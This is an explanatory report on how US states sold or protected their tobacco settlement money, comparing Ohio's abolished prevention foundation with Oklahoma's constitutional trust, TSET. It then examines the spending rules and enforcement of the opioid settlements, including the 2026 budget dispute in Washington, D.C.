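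In return the corporation received the first $30 million due before July 2003 and 29.2 percent of the payments after that, according to the Tobacco Settlement Authority (2002). It uses this money to repay the investors, and the state keeps the other 70.8 percent. The corporation was still using its share to back bonds in 2018.

The corporation separates the debt from the state's other finances. If the payments are too small to repay the bonds, investors can claim the corporation's tobacco money but generally not the state's taxes. But California and New York promised to use taxpayers' money to cover shortfalls on some of their bonds, according to ProPublica's *The Hidden Costs of Tobacco Debt*.

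A simple example shows what such a sale is worth. Suppose a state expects $100 million at the end of each year for 30 years, and investors want a return of 6 percent a year. They would pay $94.3 million now for the first payment but only $17.4 million for the last, because they have to wait 30 years for it. The price of all 30 payments is:

*$100 million × (1 − 1.06⁻³⁰) ÷ 0.06 = $1.38 billion*

The state gives up $3 billion over 30 years for $1.38 billion today. If it invested the $1.38 billion at 6 percent, it could pay itself $100 million a year for the same 30 years, so the sale is not in itself a loss.

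If people give up smoking faster than the investors expected, and each payment is 3 percent smaller than the one before, the investors receive about $2 billion instead of $3 billion. At their 6 percent rate, those payments were worth only $1.03 billion at the time of the sale, so the investors lose about a quarter of the $1.38 billion they paid, all of which the state keeps.

Most sales are less complete than this, because a state often keeps whatever is left after the corporation pays the investors. Suppose the corporation receives $100 million, owes investors $80 million and passes $20 million to the state. If the payment falls by 10 percent, the investors still get their $80 million and the state's income halves to $10 million. The state bears the whole loss until the payment has fallen by 20 percent, and the sale transfers only losses beyond that to investors.

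### Why some small debts became so large

Some governments wanted more cash than ordinary bonds would raise, so they also sold capital appreciation bonds. The borrower pays nothing on these until they mature, often after 40 years or more, and the unpaid interest compounds.

At 8 percent a year, the debt on a $10 million capital appreciation bond grows to $217 million after 40 years because the unpaid interest compounds. An ordinary $10 million bond at the same rate would cost $800,000 in interest each year, or $42 million in total including repayment of the original $10 million.

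According to ProPublica's *How Tobacco Bonds Work and What Can Go Wrong*, governments assumed that the tobacco payments would cover their ordinary bonds and leave enough to pay off the capital appreciation bonds before the 40 years were up. In the example, paying off the bond after 15 years would cost about $32 million. But cigarette sales fell faster than expected, so less money was left over each year and the debt kept growing.

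Nine states, three territories, the District of Columbia and several counties raised about $3 billion in this way and promised to repay $64 billion, according to ProPublica's *How Wall Street Tobacco Deals Left States With Billions in Toxic Debt*. These bonds were a small part of the roughly $36 billion in tobacco bonds outstanding in 2014. ProPublica analysed more than 100 deals, according to the reprint in The Bond Buyer. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, citing ProPublica, reported that investors were then receiving about 44 percent of the tobacco companies' settlement payments.

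The $64 billion figure somewhat overstates how bad the deals were, because most of the money was not due for decades. If prices rose by 3 percent a year, $64 billion due in 40 years would be worth about $20 billion today, which is still more than six times what the governments raised. The governments also did not have to repay the bonds from taxes, since none of the capital appreciation bonds that ProPublica identified had a taxpayer guarantee.

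If a government misses the final deadline for repaying investors, they keep their claim to its tobacco payments until they have received what they are owed, which could take many more years. Meanwhile, taxpayers go without money that the government could have spent on schools, health care or anything else.

### New Jersey and Niagara County

New Jersey expected about $250 million a year from the settlement. According to ProPublica's *Investors Haul in Nearly Half the Tobacco Settlement Cash*, the state sold tobacco bonds, including capital appreciation bonds, and lawmakers used the proceeds to fill gaps in the state budget. The sales therefore helped pay for current spending with future settlement income.

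The companies' payments for New Jersey have stayed roughly flat. They averaged $254 million a year from 2000 to 2026, according to NAAG's figures, although the latest was only $207 million. A debt growing at 8 percent a year doubles every nine years, so flat payments can't keep up with it.

New Jersey eventually rescued its capital appreciation bonds. Truthout's *Behind New Jersey’s Tobacco Bond Bailout, a Hedge Fund’s $100 Million Payday* quotes a critic who said speculators gained and the state's taxpayers lost. A state that wants to recover some of its tobacco income, or raise more cash from it, may have to make a deal with the investors who have a claim on it, even though they had supposedly accepted the risk of falling sales.

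Niagara County, in New York, faced the same problem on a smaller scale. By June 2013 it had become "mathematically impossible" for the county to repay its capital appreciation bonds, according to Pacific Standard's *Trapped in the Tobacco Debt Trap*. The county gained $2 million in a later refinancing. The investment firm Oppenheimer, which held the old bonds, received more than three times that amount, $5.1 million above the value at which it had listed them (ProPublica's *How One New York County Fell Into the Tobacco Debt Trap*). The county may still have been better off with $2 million than with bonds it could never repay.

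Wisconsin sold its future tobacco payments and later bought them back, as Wynn and Drilias describe in *Tobacco Settlement and Securitization and Repurchase Transactions*.

### Was it sensible to sell?

Supporters of these sales argued, with good reason, that a state could take a guaranteed sum in place of payments that depended on smoking rates, lawsuits and the behaviour of rival cigarette makers. According to the North Dakota Legislature, Heidi Heitkamp, then the state's attorney general, told legislators in 1999 that Philip Morris expected the industry to lose 30 percent of its US market in ten years. The largest companies' shipments fell by 34 percent from 1999 to 2009, and the decline has been much faster since 2020.

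Because of that risk, investors demanded higher interest on tobacco bonds than on bonds backed by taxes, so they paid less for each future dollar. In the earlier example, a state that could borrow at 5 percent against its taxes would raise $1.54 billion from the same $100 million a year, about $160 million more than from the tobacco bonds. A state might reasonably accept the lower price to be rid of the risk, but the trade makes less sense if the state keeps the first losses or later rescues the investors.

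The transfer of risk was also worth less than it first appears. When people smoke less, a state that has kept its payments receives less money, but in time it should also treat fewer sick smokers. A state that has sold its payments and spent the cash still has the medical costs but no longer has the yearly income meant to help cover them.

How a state spent the cash therefore matters more than the sale itself. Spending it on a hospital or a long prevention programme could benefit the people whose future payments the state had sold, while filling a budget gap leaves them little. ProPublica found that New York counties most often used the cash to repay older debts, which saved interest on those debts but replaced them with more expensive borrowing.

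Critics also object that tobacco bonds give governments a reason to want people to keep smoking. GlobalCapital's *Tobacco securitizations stink* calls attention to the "perversity" of the deals. But states that keep their settlement payments also gain from cigarette sales, as does every state that taxes cigarettes. A state that sells all its settlement payments passes its stake in them to investors. If it instead keeps what is left after the bond payments, falling sales reduce its share before they reduce the investors', so a successful campaign against smoking can hurt a budget that depends on that share.

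The sales also show that states could protect tobacco money from later legislatures when they wanted to. Illinois sold tobacco payments through a corporation called the Railsplitter Tobacco Settlement Authority. According to the Authority (2017), the state irrevocably instructed the agent that handles the companies' payments to send the sold money directly to a trustee for the bondholders. The trustee must put the money towards expenses and bond payments within ten business days. Legislators don't vote on the money each year, and bondholders have a contract they can enforce. Most states gave their prevention programmes neither of these protections.

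## Two tobacco endowments, in Ohio and Oklahoma

In 2000 Ohio and Oklahoma each used settlement money to create a health fund with its own board, and tried to stop later legislators from taking the money. Ohio relied on an ordinary statute, while Oklahoma's voters amended the state constitution. Ohio's legislature abolished its fund in 2008. Oklahoma's fund held $2.2 billion in April 2026, although legislators have tried several times to change it.

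### Ohio's foundation

Ohio expected to receive $10.1 billion from the settlement by 2025. Its legislature, the General Assembly, divided the money among eight funds and assigned nearly $235 million to tobacco control. It also created the Tobacco Use Prevention and Control Foundation, whose 20-member board could run programmes itself or pay others to run them.

The foundation had more protection than an ordinary state agency. According to the Ohio Court of Appeals' opinion in *Board of Trustees v. Boyce* (2009), the state treasurer held the foundation's endowment fund, but the statute kept the fund outside the state treasury. The statute also named the foundation as the fund's trustee, and the treasurer could pay out money only when the board authorized it. The fund could buy company shares, which Ohio's constitution does not allow for state money.

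In return, the foundation had to support itself. In the statute, the legislature barred transfers from the state's general revenue and warned the foundation not to expect money beyond its share of the settlement. The foundation therefore had good reason to save, and by the spring of 2008 its fund held about $270 million, more than the legislature had assigned it in 2000.

### Five weeks in 2008

On 2 April 2008, with Ohio's economy weakening, the governor and legislative leaders announced a $1.57 billion plan to create jobs. They intended to take about $230 million of that from the foundation.

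The board tried to move the money first, voting on 4 April to transfer $190 million to the American Legacy Foundation, the national foundation now called the Truth Initiative. Legacy was not part of Ohio's government, so the legislature would have found it much harder to get the money back.

Four days later, the foundation's director signed a contract with Legacy and asked the treasurer to sell $190 million of investments. That same day, the legislature passed a law ordering the treasurer to sell the whole endowment. The law reserved $40 million for the foundation's existing obligations and sent the rest to a jobs fund. The treasurer did not pay Legacy, according to PR Newswire's *Ohio Smokers Lose Big as Two-Year Legal Battle Comes to an End*.

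The foundation sued on 9 April, but within a week its board had withdrawn the request to pay Legacy. Legacy then joined the lawsuit and argued that it already had a binding contract.

On 6 May, less than five weeks after the governor's announcement, the legislature passed a second law that abolished the foundation, the body with the strongest reason to defend the fund. The Department of Health took over the foundation's legal affairs, including its pending lawsuit, and soon became a defendant in that same case. On 27 May, Robert Miller and David Weinmann, two former smokers who had used the foundation's programmes, brought their own case.

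The second law gave up to $40 million to the Department of Health for tobacco prevention and the rest to the jobs fund. The Ohio Supreme Court later put that remainder at about $190 million, while the Court of Appeals put it at about $230 million. The higher figure fits better with the size of the endowment, which The Ohio Channel's *Did Legislature Violate Constitution in Diverting Proceeds of Tobacco Use Prevention Fund* gives as $264 million.

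### Why the courts found no trust

Miller and Weinmann argued that the legislature had created a trust in 2000 and could not take the money back. The trial court agreed in August 2009. It found that the arrangement had a trustee (the foundation), property (the endowment) and beneficiaries (Ohio's young people and tobacco users), and noted that the legislature had not reserved a right to cancel it. The court also thought the state could have paid for its jobs plan in other ways.

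The Court of Appeals reversed that decision in December 2009, and the Ohio Supreme Court unanimously sided with the state on 22 December 2010. In *Tobacco Use Prevention & Control Found. Bd. of Trustees v. Boyce*, Pfeifer (2010) began with the principle that the legislature may pass any law that the state or federal constitution does not forbid. One legislature cannot bind the next, so a statute passed in 2000 could not prevent legislators from passing a different one in 2008.

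Only a constitution could restrict how later legislatures used the money. Pfeifer listed five states whose constitutions restricted the use of tobacco settlement money: Florida, Idaho, Louisiana, Montana and Oklahoma. Ohio's constitution reserved lottery revenue for education but had no such rule for tobacco money.

The smokers and Legacy had several pieces of evidence that the legislature meant to give the money up for good. Pfeifer had an answer to each:

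- The fund was outside the state treasury. Pfeifer replied that Ohio often uses such accounts, because agencies must otherwise return money they haven't spent by the end of the budget period.
- The fund could buy shares. Pfeifer called this argument plausible, but thought that the legislature simply wanted the money to grow while it waited to be spent.
- The legislature had already paid the money over to the foundation. Pfeifer replied that the foundation was a state agency, and giving money to an agency is not the same as spending it.
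- State pension funds hold money in a similar way. Pfeifer replied that pension funds hold it for named people, and the foundation did not.

The last of these answers is a problem for any fund that serves the general public. The state owes a retired teacher her pension, but nobody can identify the teenagers who will never start smoking because of an advertising campaign. Even Miller and Weinmann, who had used the foundation's programmes, had no right to the money.

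Two judges agreed with the result but thought the legislature could have protected the money better. Judge Gallagher believed the legislature had arguably intended to create a permanent trust but failed to do so properly, mainly because it never specified the beneficiaries. Judge Harsha thought the mistake came earlier, when the settlement payments entered the state treasury. Ohio's constitution limits appropriations to two years, so in his view nobody could move the money from the treasury into a permanent trust. The legislature would have had to send the payments directly to an outside account. Illinois later used a similar method to protect its bondholders.

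Either method might not have worked in Ohio. The court's main opinion relied heavily on the rule that one legislature can't bind the next, which would also have applied to a better-drafted statute.

### Could the foundation have saved the money?

Legacy lost for a narrower reason, because the foundation's board had discussed the $190 million transfer in a closed session. That breached Ohio's Open Meetings Act, so the board's vote was invalid and no contract existed. Legacy's side complained that the attorney general's office had kept the board's lawyer away from the meeting, which stopped the board from using an exception in the Act. Pfeifer answered that the board could have held the whole discussion in public.

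A public meeting might not have been enough. The trial court had found other faults with the contract, including that the board had unlawfully delegated its powers and never approved the final terms. The legislature could also have passed its law before the treasurer paid.

The foundation might have had a better chance if it had acted before the state wanted the money. In January 2008, the Ohio Attorney General (2008) advised the foundation that it could form a separate nonprofit corporation and need not control its board. An earlier transfer to such a corporation, after a public debate, would have looked less like an attempt to evade the legislature. But the Supreme Court later said that the foundation, unlike the pension boards, had no authority to create a separate entity to hold funds, so this plan might have failed too.

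### After the foundation closed

The state's anti-smoking programme shrank quickly. The Ohio Legislative Service Commission's *Catalog of Budget Line Items* (2009) shows $1.34 million for the foundation's staff in 2008 and nothing from 2009. The Department of Health could continue the work with at most 15 percent of the endowment. After the ruling, a lawyer on the losing side said Ohio was "dead last" in anti-smoking spending per person, according to Nonprofit Quarterly's *Ohio Court Rules Tobacco Settlement Funds Fair Game*. She had an interest in making the loss look bad, but the budget figures are consistent with her claim.

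The Health Policy Institute of Ohio's *Ohio Supreme Court OKs shifting Tobacco Fund money* (2010) reports that Ohio used part of the money to extend Medicaid to children in families with incomes between two and three times the poverty line. Expanding Medicaid is easier to defend than a general jobs plan, and some legislators may have considered it a better use of the money than advertising against smoking. But it still took money from a programme that Ohio had promised to fund and that had no recourse to general revenue.

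Because the courts froze the money for much of the case, the legislature's original plan also failed to provide the quick boost to the economy that the governor had announced in April 2008.

### Oklahoma's constitutional trust

Oklahoma's voters created the Tobacco Settlement Endowment Trust (TSET) on 7 November 2000 by approving State Question 692. The state's governor, attorney general and legislative leaders had agreed they wanted to keep the money away from future legislators, according to the Oklahoma Supreme Court's *Tobacco Settlement Endowment Trust Fund v. Kevin Stitt*. The Oklahoma Policy Institute's *Tobacco Settlement Endowment Trust (TSET)* describes Oklahoma as the only state with a constitutionally protected trust of this kind. Pfeifer's list suggests that other states also have constitutional protection, even if in a different form.

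The Oklahoma Constitution's *Tobacco Settlement Endowment Trust Fund* section phased in the deposits. TSET received at least 50 percent of the tobacco payments in fiscal year 2002, and its minimum share rose by five percentage points a year until it reached 75 percent in 2007. Lowering that minimum would require another constitutional amendment. The legislature may appropriate 18.75 percent of each payment, and the attorney general's office receives the other 6.25 percent.

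TSET may spend only what it earns from interest, dividends and investment gains. One board invests the money and another decides how to spend the earnings:

| | Board of Investors | Board of Directors |
|---|---|---|
| Job | Invests the fund | Spends the earnings |
| Members | 5 | 7 |
| Chosen by | Governor, leaders of both houses and state auditor; the treasurer chairs | Governor, leaders of both houses, attorney general, treasurer, auditor and schools superintendent |
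| Terms of appointed members | 4 years | 7 years |
| Required expertise | Investment management | Health care, or programmes for children or older people |

No more than four directors may belong to the same political party, and every congressional district must have at least one. The directors' terms end in different years. A governor who wanted to control the spending would have to persuade directors chosen by other officials, in some cases years earlier.

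The constitution allows the directors to fund cancer research, health care, education and other services for children, and programmes for older people, as well as programmes to prevent smoking or help people quit. In fiscal year 2024, TSET budgeted $77.7 million for all its purposes, about 4 percent of the $1.86 billion it held that June.

*In Win for Public Health, Oklahoma Supreme Court Upholds Independence* (King, 2026) credits TSET with contributing to a fall in smoking among Oklahoma adults, from 28.7 percent in 2001 to 14.1 percent in 2024. King works for the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids. TSET's telephone helpline has served over 600,000 people since 2003 and has probably helped some of them quit. But smoking fell across the country during those years, and the figures don't show how much of Oklahoma's decline came from TSET.

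### Attempts to change the trust

In 2020 Oklahomans voted on a proposal to reverse the division of the payments, giving the legislature 75 percent and TSET 25 percent. The legislature would have had to spend its share on Medicaid, according to the Oklahoma Policy Institute's *State Question 814*. The proposal would have slowed the fund's growth without taking the money already in it. Voters rejected it, according to Vote Smart.

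In the next dispute, legislators asked TSET for $50 million towards a children's hospital in Oklahoma City, and TSET declined to commit the money immediately, according to KGOU's *Controversial Oklahoma TSET law unconstitutional, high court rules* (2026). The request was not obviously outside TSET's purpose, since the constitution particularly emphasizes health care for children. The disagreement was partly about who should decide how to spend the money.

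In May 2025 the legislature passed House Bill 2783, which would have let each official remove, at any time, the director he or she had appointed. The bill passed easily despite warnings from medical and anti-smoking groups, according to KJRH's *TSET law unconstitutional, OK Supreme Court rules*, and became law without the governor's signature. It would have let four of the seven officials replace a majority of the board if they disliked its decisions, though it did not take any money from TSET.

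TSET sued on 1 July 2025, and the Oklahoma Supreme Court suspended the law in August, before it took effect. On 13 January 2026 the court struck it down, eight to one. The constitution provides that directors "shall serve seven-year terms of office", and the court held that a term someone else can end at any time is not a seven-year term. It had reached a similar conclusion about a city official in 1913.

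State officials had argued that the legislature could provide for removal because the constitution did not mention it. The court replied that the constitution allows removal for cause on several other state boards, and that TSET's founders had left out such a provision. The officials also relied on a clause that lets the legislature pass laws to "further implement" the trust. The court held that such laws cannot contradict the constitution, and said nobody had shown that fixed terms stopped the directors from doing their work. It left open whether the legislature could provide for the removal of a director who was too ill to serve.

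The dissenting judge, Travis Jett, thought that a lower court should have heard the case first and that TSET had not shown any harm, because no official had yet tried to replace a director. He did not defend the law itself. The majority held that the threat to the directors' terms was harm enough. That gave TSET an advantage over Ohio's foundation, which had also sued promptly but which the legislature could abolish before trial.

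Oklahoma's legislators then turned to the voters again. In March 2026, the House passed a version of House Joint Resolution 1077 that proposed eliminating TSET's Board of Directors, according to BillSponsor's *Oklahoma House Joint Resolution 1077* (2026). A month later, a Senate committee approved a version that would have moved $1 billion from TSET to a new fund under the legislature's control.

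In Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmakers unveil plan to tap $1B in voter-restricted fund* (2026), Senate leader Lonnie Paxton said that elected legislators also had good ideas for improving health, such as helping rural hospitals pay off their debts. Senator Mary Boren replied that powerful people were angry because TSET had told legislators to apply for grants like everyone else. She expected them to use the new fund for political deals.

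Supporters said they would invest the $1 billion and spend the earnings, but the report says that legislators could have spent the fund down. Even if legislators had kept the $1 billion intact, TSET would have lost almost half of its $2.2 billion. At the 2024 rate of spending, its yearly budget would have fallen from about $92 million to $50 million.

The proposal did not reach the voters in 2026. On 13 May, KGOU's *Up to 5 state questions from Oklahoma lawmakers coming up this election* (2026) listed the questions for that year's ballots, and the proposal was not among them. The legislature finished its session the next day.

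Political pressure can also reach TSET through its investments. *TSET investment policy on Oklahoma values draws legal questions* (Monies, 2026) reports that in August 2026 a TSET board member objected to a new policy that considered "Oklahoma values" when hiring money managers. A former attorney general warned of legal risks, but the investment board hired a manager while it waited for the current attorney general's opinion. The constitution protects TSET's investment decisions less than its spending, because it lets the legislature restrict how the board invests.

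### Arkansas

Arkansas gave its settlement money legal protection somewhere between Ohio's and Oklahoma's in strength. In 2000 its voters approved an initiative that directed the money to health programmes. About a third went to tobacco control, according to an evaluation by RAND, a research organization. That is roughly nine times the 3.5 percent that GAO found for 46 states from 2000 to 2005. The initiative was a statute, but Arkansas legislators need a two-thirds vote in both houses to change a law that voters have passed.

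Arkansas also made much of its money available for current programmes, whereas Oklahoma's directors had to wait for their fund to grow. A state can therefore protect money for its intended purpose without putting most of it into an endowment.

### How much did the lock matter?

Oklahoma's constitution may not explain everything that went better there. States may adopt strong locks because their voters and politicians already care about the fund's purpose. Oklahoma's voters supported TSET in 2000 and protected its income in 2020, and legislators who knew this might have hesitated to raid even an unlocked fund. Ohio also took its money during an economic downturn, when it had more reason to look for spare cash.

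The events of 2025 are better evidence that the lock itself made a difference. The legislature tried to change TSET's board with House Bill 2783, and the court stopped it only because the directors' terms were in the constitution. If the terms had been in a statute, the bill could have changed them. TSET might still have refused to pay for the hospital, but its directors would have known that they could lose their seats for refusing.

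The exact wording of the constitutional amendment also mattered, because it specified the length of the directors' terms and so gave the court a clear rule to enforce. TSET would have had a much weaker case if the amendment had only called for an "independent board".

The drawback of Oklahoma's arrangement is slow spending. If TSET puts $60 million into the fund and spends 4 percent of it a year, it can spend $2.4 million a year and, ignoring any growth, would take 25 years to spend as much as it deposited. A smoker who wanted help in 2002 gained little from a fund that was still small. But TSET can plan a long programme more easily than an agency that depends on a yearly vote.

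Ohio's foundation had the opposite problem. It saved money without strong enough protection against diversion. If it had spent the original $235 million over eight years, it could have paid for about $29 million of programmes a year, and the legislature would have had little left to take in 2008. The foundation would then have needed a new source of money, but Ohio's smokers would have received more of the benefit. Saving can therefore be riskier than spending early when a fund is not strongly protected.

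Strong legal protection for a fund can also keep money where it is no longer most useful. Smoking in Oklahoma has fallen by half since 2001, and rural hospitals may now need the money more than another anti-smoking campaign does. TSET can adapt to some extent because its constitutional purposes are broad. For the same reason, the constitution does not guarantee any particular amount for tobacco control, and the directors could move most of the spending to other health programmes within the rules.

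Oklahoma's voters can still change the endowment's purpose if they think it is outdated, which answers much of the objection that the founders bound later generations. How well this works depends partly on who votes. The Senate committee wanted to put the $1 billion transfer on the ballot for the August primary runoff, the election with the lowest turnout.

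## Opioid settlements and their written spending rules

Ohio and Oklahoma wrote their own protections for tobacco money because the 1998 settlement contained no spending rule. State and local governments that settled with the opioid industry from 2021 put spending rules in the settlements themselves. The governments had accused companies of fuelling an addiction crisis by recklessly marketing and distributing prescription painkillers. Those companies are paying roughly $58 billion, according to KFF Health News' *Leadership Vacuum*.

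A $26 billion opioid settlement reached with four companies in 2021 pays out through 2038 (WFAE's *Drug overdoses are down in Buncombe* (2026)). A $7.4 billion settlement with Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin, and its owners, the Sackler family, took effect in May 2026 (Shoreline Area News' *Purdue/Sackler opioid settlement takes effect* (2026)).

The officials who negotiated the settlements listed suggested uses and set other limits to avoid repeating what happened with the tobacco settlement money, according to CBS News' *Sock hops and concerts. Here's how some places spent opioid settlement cash* (2025). In CBS News' *From Narcan to gun silencers, opioid settlement cash pays law enforcement tabs*, Stephen Loyd, an addiction doctor who served as an expert in several of the lawsuits, said that drones and police salaries were not "in the spirit of what we wanted to use the money for".

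### What the agreements require

Michigan's agreement with the drug distributors McKesson, Cardinal Health and AmerisourceBergen requires governments to spend at least 85 percent of the money, paid over 18 years, on "opioid remediation", meaning care, treatment and other programmes that address opioid misuse or its effects. At least 70 percent must go to future remediation. The agreement is attached to the Wayne County Circuit Court's *Final Consent Judgment and Dismissal of Settling Distributors with Prejudice* (2022).

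Of every $100 million, a state and its local governments must spend at least $70 million on future work. They can use another $15 million to reimburse themselves for past programmes and spend the last $15 million on anything, although such spending is "disfavored" under the agreement.

Other companies' settlements have different minimums. The Michigan Association of Counties' *National Opioid Settlements Spending and Reporting Requirements* (2025) lists 85 percent for Allergan, Teva and Walmart, 86.5 percent for Janssen, 95 percent for Walgreens and Kroger, and 95.5 percent for CVS. Under the CVS agreement, the other 4.5 percent can go only to certain lawyers' fees.

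The rule about future remediation lets counties spend settlement money on existing programs. The Michigan Association of Counties explains that "future" refers to activities that have not yet taken place, so they need not be new. A county that has run a clinic for ten years can use the money for next year's costs and spend no more on treatment than before.

The agreements also come with a list of approved uses. Under the State of Indiana's *List of Opioid Remediation Uses* (2022), states "shall" give priority to certain core strategies, such as distributing naloxone, a drug that reverses overdoses, and providing medication for addiction. A draft list for a later agreement, National Opioid Settlement's *Non-Exhaustive List of Qualifying Opioid Remediation* (2026), uses "may" instead of "shall". There are more than 100 suggested uses, according to HealthDay's *Agencies in New York and beyond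 pass the buck*, and a government can also argue for one that isn't on the list.

By default, the distributors' agreement gives 15 percent of the money to the state and 15 percent to its local governments. The remaining 70 percent goes into an abatement fund for future remediation. A committee with at least as many local as state representatives advises on how to spend that fund. But a state and its local governments can agree on a different division, and many have:

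- California gives 15 percent to the state, 15 percent to the governments that sued and 70 percent to local remediation, according to Southwestern Law School's *Opioid Litigation Presentation Outline* (2022).
- Washington State splits its Purdue money equally between the state and 125 cities and counties.
- Iowa requires 75 percent to go to core strategies and provides for the recovery of money that cities misuse (State of Iowa's *Iowa Opioid Allocation* (2022)).
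- Louisiana gave its sheriffs 20 percent, and they spent millions on police equipment and technology, as Pattani, Zuraw and Botic (2026), in *A State Gave Sheriffs 20% of Its Opioid Settlement Cash*, reported.

Local governments had good bargaining power because many could bring their own lawsuits. The distributors offered extra payments to states whose local governments gave up their claims. One of these incentives is worth up to $928 million nationally, and a state can lose its share if a new local lawsuit gets far enough in court.

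The national reporting rule covers only money that governments spend on things other than remediation. Most of the settlements require governments to report this spending twice a year, and the reports are public. A police department that buys a car and calls it prevention does not have to report the purchase under the national rule, though some states require fuller reports.

### Who can enforce the rules

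The distributors and the states can enforce the agreement, and some local governments have limited rights to do so. A state can challenge how its cities and counties use the money, and some of them can challenge the state. State courts decide whether a purchase counts as remediation. A treatment clinic or the parents of someone who died of an overdose can't sue under the agreement, just as health charities couldn't sue under the tobacco settlement.

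The companies' remedy for breaches of the 85 percent minimum is small. If the governments in one state are due $1 billion and spend $700 million of it on remediation, they fall $150 million short of the minimum. The distributors can seek to reduce later payments by at most 5 percent of that shortfall, or $7.5 million. They must first discuss the matter with a national enforcement committee, and they can't reduce any payment reserved for future remediation.

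A breach could also take years to establish, because the minimum applies to the 18 years as a whole. A state that received equal annual payments and spent 30 percent of each on other things would not exceed its 15 percent allowance until the tenth year.

State officials have stronger powers but don't always use them. In New York, the Office of Addiction Services and Supports can audit local programmes and withhold future money from local governments that break certain rules. It had not withheld any by July 2026, HealthDay reported. Jasmine Budnella of the advocacy group VOCAL-NY told KFF Health News that New York's agencies refer complaints to one another. Counties there had bought surveillance cameras and tools to extract data from locked phones. These purchases were probably legal, so a more active regulator might not have been able to stop them.

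### Where the money has gone

The best national evidence comes from a database that KFF Health News, a nonprofit newsroom, compiles with researchers at Johns Hopkins University and Shatterproof, an addiction charity. They request public records, search government websites and sort the entries by use. For 2025 they found about $3.7 billion in spending and commitments among more than 17,500 entries, according to KFF Health News' *Opioid Settlement Cash and Homelessness*. More than $340 million of this, about 9 percent, went to housing.

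Published figures for 2024 give a fuller breakdown. That year governments spent or committed nearly $2.7 billion, including these amounts:

| Use in 2024 | Millions of dollars | Share of total (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Addiction treatment | 615 | 23 |
| Overdose reversal drugs and training | 279 | 10 |
| Prevention | 237 | 9 |
| Housing for people with substance use disorders | 227 | 8 |
| Law enforcement | 61 | 2 |

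The first four uses account for about half the total. The other half was not necessarily misspent, because these headline figures leave out some plausible uses. California, for example, had earlier put more than $51 million into expanding its addiction treatment workforce, according to Partnership to End Addiction's *New Database Catalogs More than 7,000 Ways Opioid Settlement Cash*. Even the law enforcement figure includes some work that health experts support, such as sending social workers with police to overdose calls.

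The database has large gaps. Some governments publish no reports or don't separate their spending by year, and about 20 percent of the money couldn't be tracked in 2024. KFF Health News' *Opioid Settlement 2024 Expenditures Methodology* (2025) explains that the compilers changed their methods after the first year, and they warn against comparing the first two databases. So the increase from $2.7 billion to $3.7 billion a year later may partly reflect changes in what they could count. Both totals also include commitments, so some of the money may still be in government accounts.

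The compilers did estimate how much was unspent for 2022 and 2023 combined, when states and local governments received more than $6 billion. These governments spent or committed about a third, set aside another third (about $2 billion) for later use, and left no usable public record of the rest. Setting money aside can be sensible, because people will still need treatment after the payments stop. But savings can also be diverted, as happened when Ohio took its tobacco foundation's savings for other uses.

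Some purchases in the database have little obvious connection to addiction. CBS News' *Dubious buys raise alarm over local control of opioid cash* (2026) lists $150,000 for street lighting in Camden, New Jersey, and $130,000 for surveillance cameras in Carmel, Indiana. Irvington, New Jersey, spent more than $600,000 on concerts, including popcorn and cotton candy machines and trailers for the performers.

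Truthout's *New Jersey Cops Are Using Opioid Settlement Funds* reported that police in Wall Township, New Jersey, spent more than $30,000 on gym equipment. Seventeen police agencies in the state spent over $1.5 million on vehicles and related costs.

These purchases are small compared with the national total. Pain News Network's *New Jersey Town 'Wasted' Opioid Settlement Money on Concerts* mentions that Arizona decided to transfer $115 million of settlement money to its prison system to help close a budget deficit. That is far more than all of these purchases combined.

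### The 2026 dispute in Washington, D.C.

Washington, D.C., expects more than $100 million from the settlements. In June 2026 its council passed a budget for fiscal year 2027 that used some of this money for costs the city had previously paid from its general budget. About $2.3 million would go to the city's share of Medicaid and at least $5.5 million to addiction treatment centres, according to HealthDay's *Budget battle erupts in nations capital over opioid settlement money* (2026). Together these amounts exceed the roughly $5.6 million a year that the city would receive if $100 million were spread evenly over 18 years.

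The national agreements clearly permit spending on treatment, and the Medicaid money might also qualify if it pays for addiction care. But the city has its own stricter law, under which money from its opioid fund "shall supplement, and not supplant".

The table shows why that law matters. It assumes, for illustration, that the city spends $50 million a year on treatment and that the whole $7.8 million is treatment spending.

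| Millions of dollars | Before | Settlement money replaces taxes | Settlement money adds to taxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| General taxes spent on treatment | 50.0 | 42.2 | 50.0 |
| Settlement money spent on treatment | 0.0 | 7.8 | 7.8 |
| **Total spent on treatment** | **50.0** | **50.0** | **57.8** |
| General taxes freed for other uses | 0.0 | 7.8 | 0.0 |

In the last two columns, the city spends all $7.8 million on treatment and would meet the national rules. Patients get more treatment only in the last column. In the middle column, the city can spend the freed $7.8 million on anything, including things the settlements would not allow.

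More than 80 people and 30 organizations signed a letter protesting DC's plan for its opioid settlement money, according to WTOP News' *DC faces criticism over plan to use opioid settlement money* (2026). The city's own advisory commission on the settlement money argued over the plan on 15 July, Spears and Pattani (2026) reported in *Budget Battle Erupts in Nation's Capital Over Opioid Settlement Money*. The commission's chair, Chad Jackson, who is himself in recovery, said he was fairly confident the city would have paid for what the plan covered anyway "because they have to be funded".

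Two days later the attorney general, Brian Schwalb, and the head of the council's health committee, Christina Henderson, wrote to the Department of Behavioral Health. They asked it to explain by 31 July how it had decided that the Medicaid payment was legal. The department did not tell reporters whether it had met the deadline.

The department said it was committed to following the law. It pointed out that the council had passed a legally certified budget, and that the money would support 17 community providers. Those providers had served nearly 9,800 residents the year before, including 3,500 receiving medication for opioid addiction.

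General taxes were already paying for some of this care, so the number of people the providers serve does not show whether the city broke its law. The department would have a better defence if the city could no longer afford what it had been paying. Suppose falling tax revenue would have forced the city to cut treatment spending from $50 million to $42.2 million. The middle column would then show settlement money preserving $7.8 million of care that patients would otherwise have lost.

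Jackson's argument is strongest for Medicaid, because a city can't easily stop paying its share of the programme. The argument is less certain for the treatment centres, because a council could cut their grants when money is short.

KFF Health News found that New Brunswick, New Jersey, spent $520,000 of opioid settlement money on homeless services and told the state that the money was for "budgetary offsets and allocations". In November 2026, Assemblywoman Maureen Rowan introduced a bill to stop New Jersey officials from using opioid money for things their regular budgets would normally cover.

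### The case for flexible use

Officials who want flexibility argue that local leaders know their communities best. In Buncombe County, North Carolina, overdose deaths fell from 152 in 2023 to 82 in 2025. The county had received $8.9 million from the 2021 settlement, and Victoria Reichard, its behavioral health manager, gave much of the credit to a team of paramedics and to more than 70,000 naloxone kits. She estimated that the county's changes had saved 100 to 130 lives, WFAE reported. The county's estimate is hard to check, because deaths could have fallen for other reasons. Still, both programmes address overdoses directly, and a county can start them without waiting for the state.

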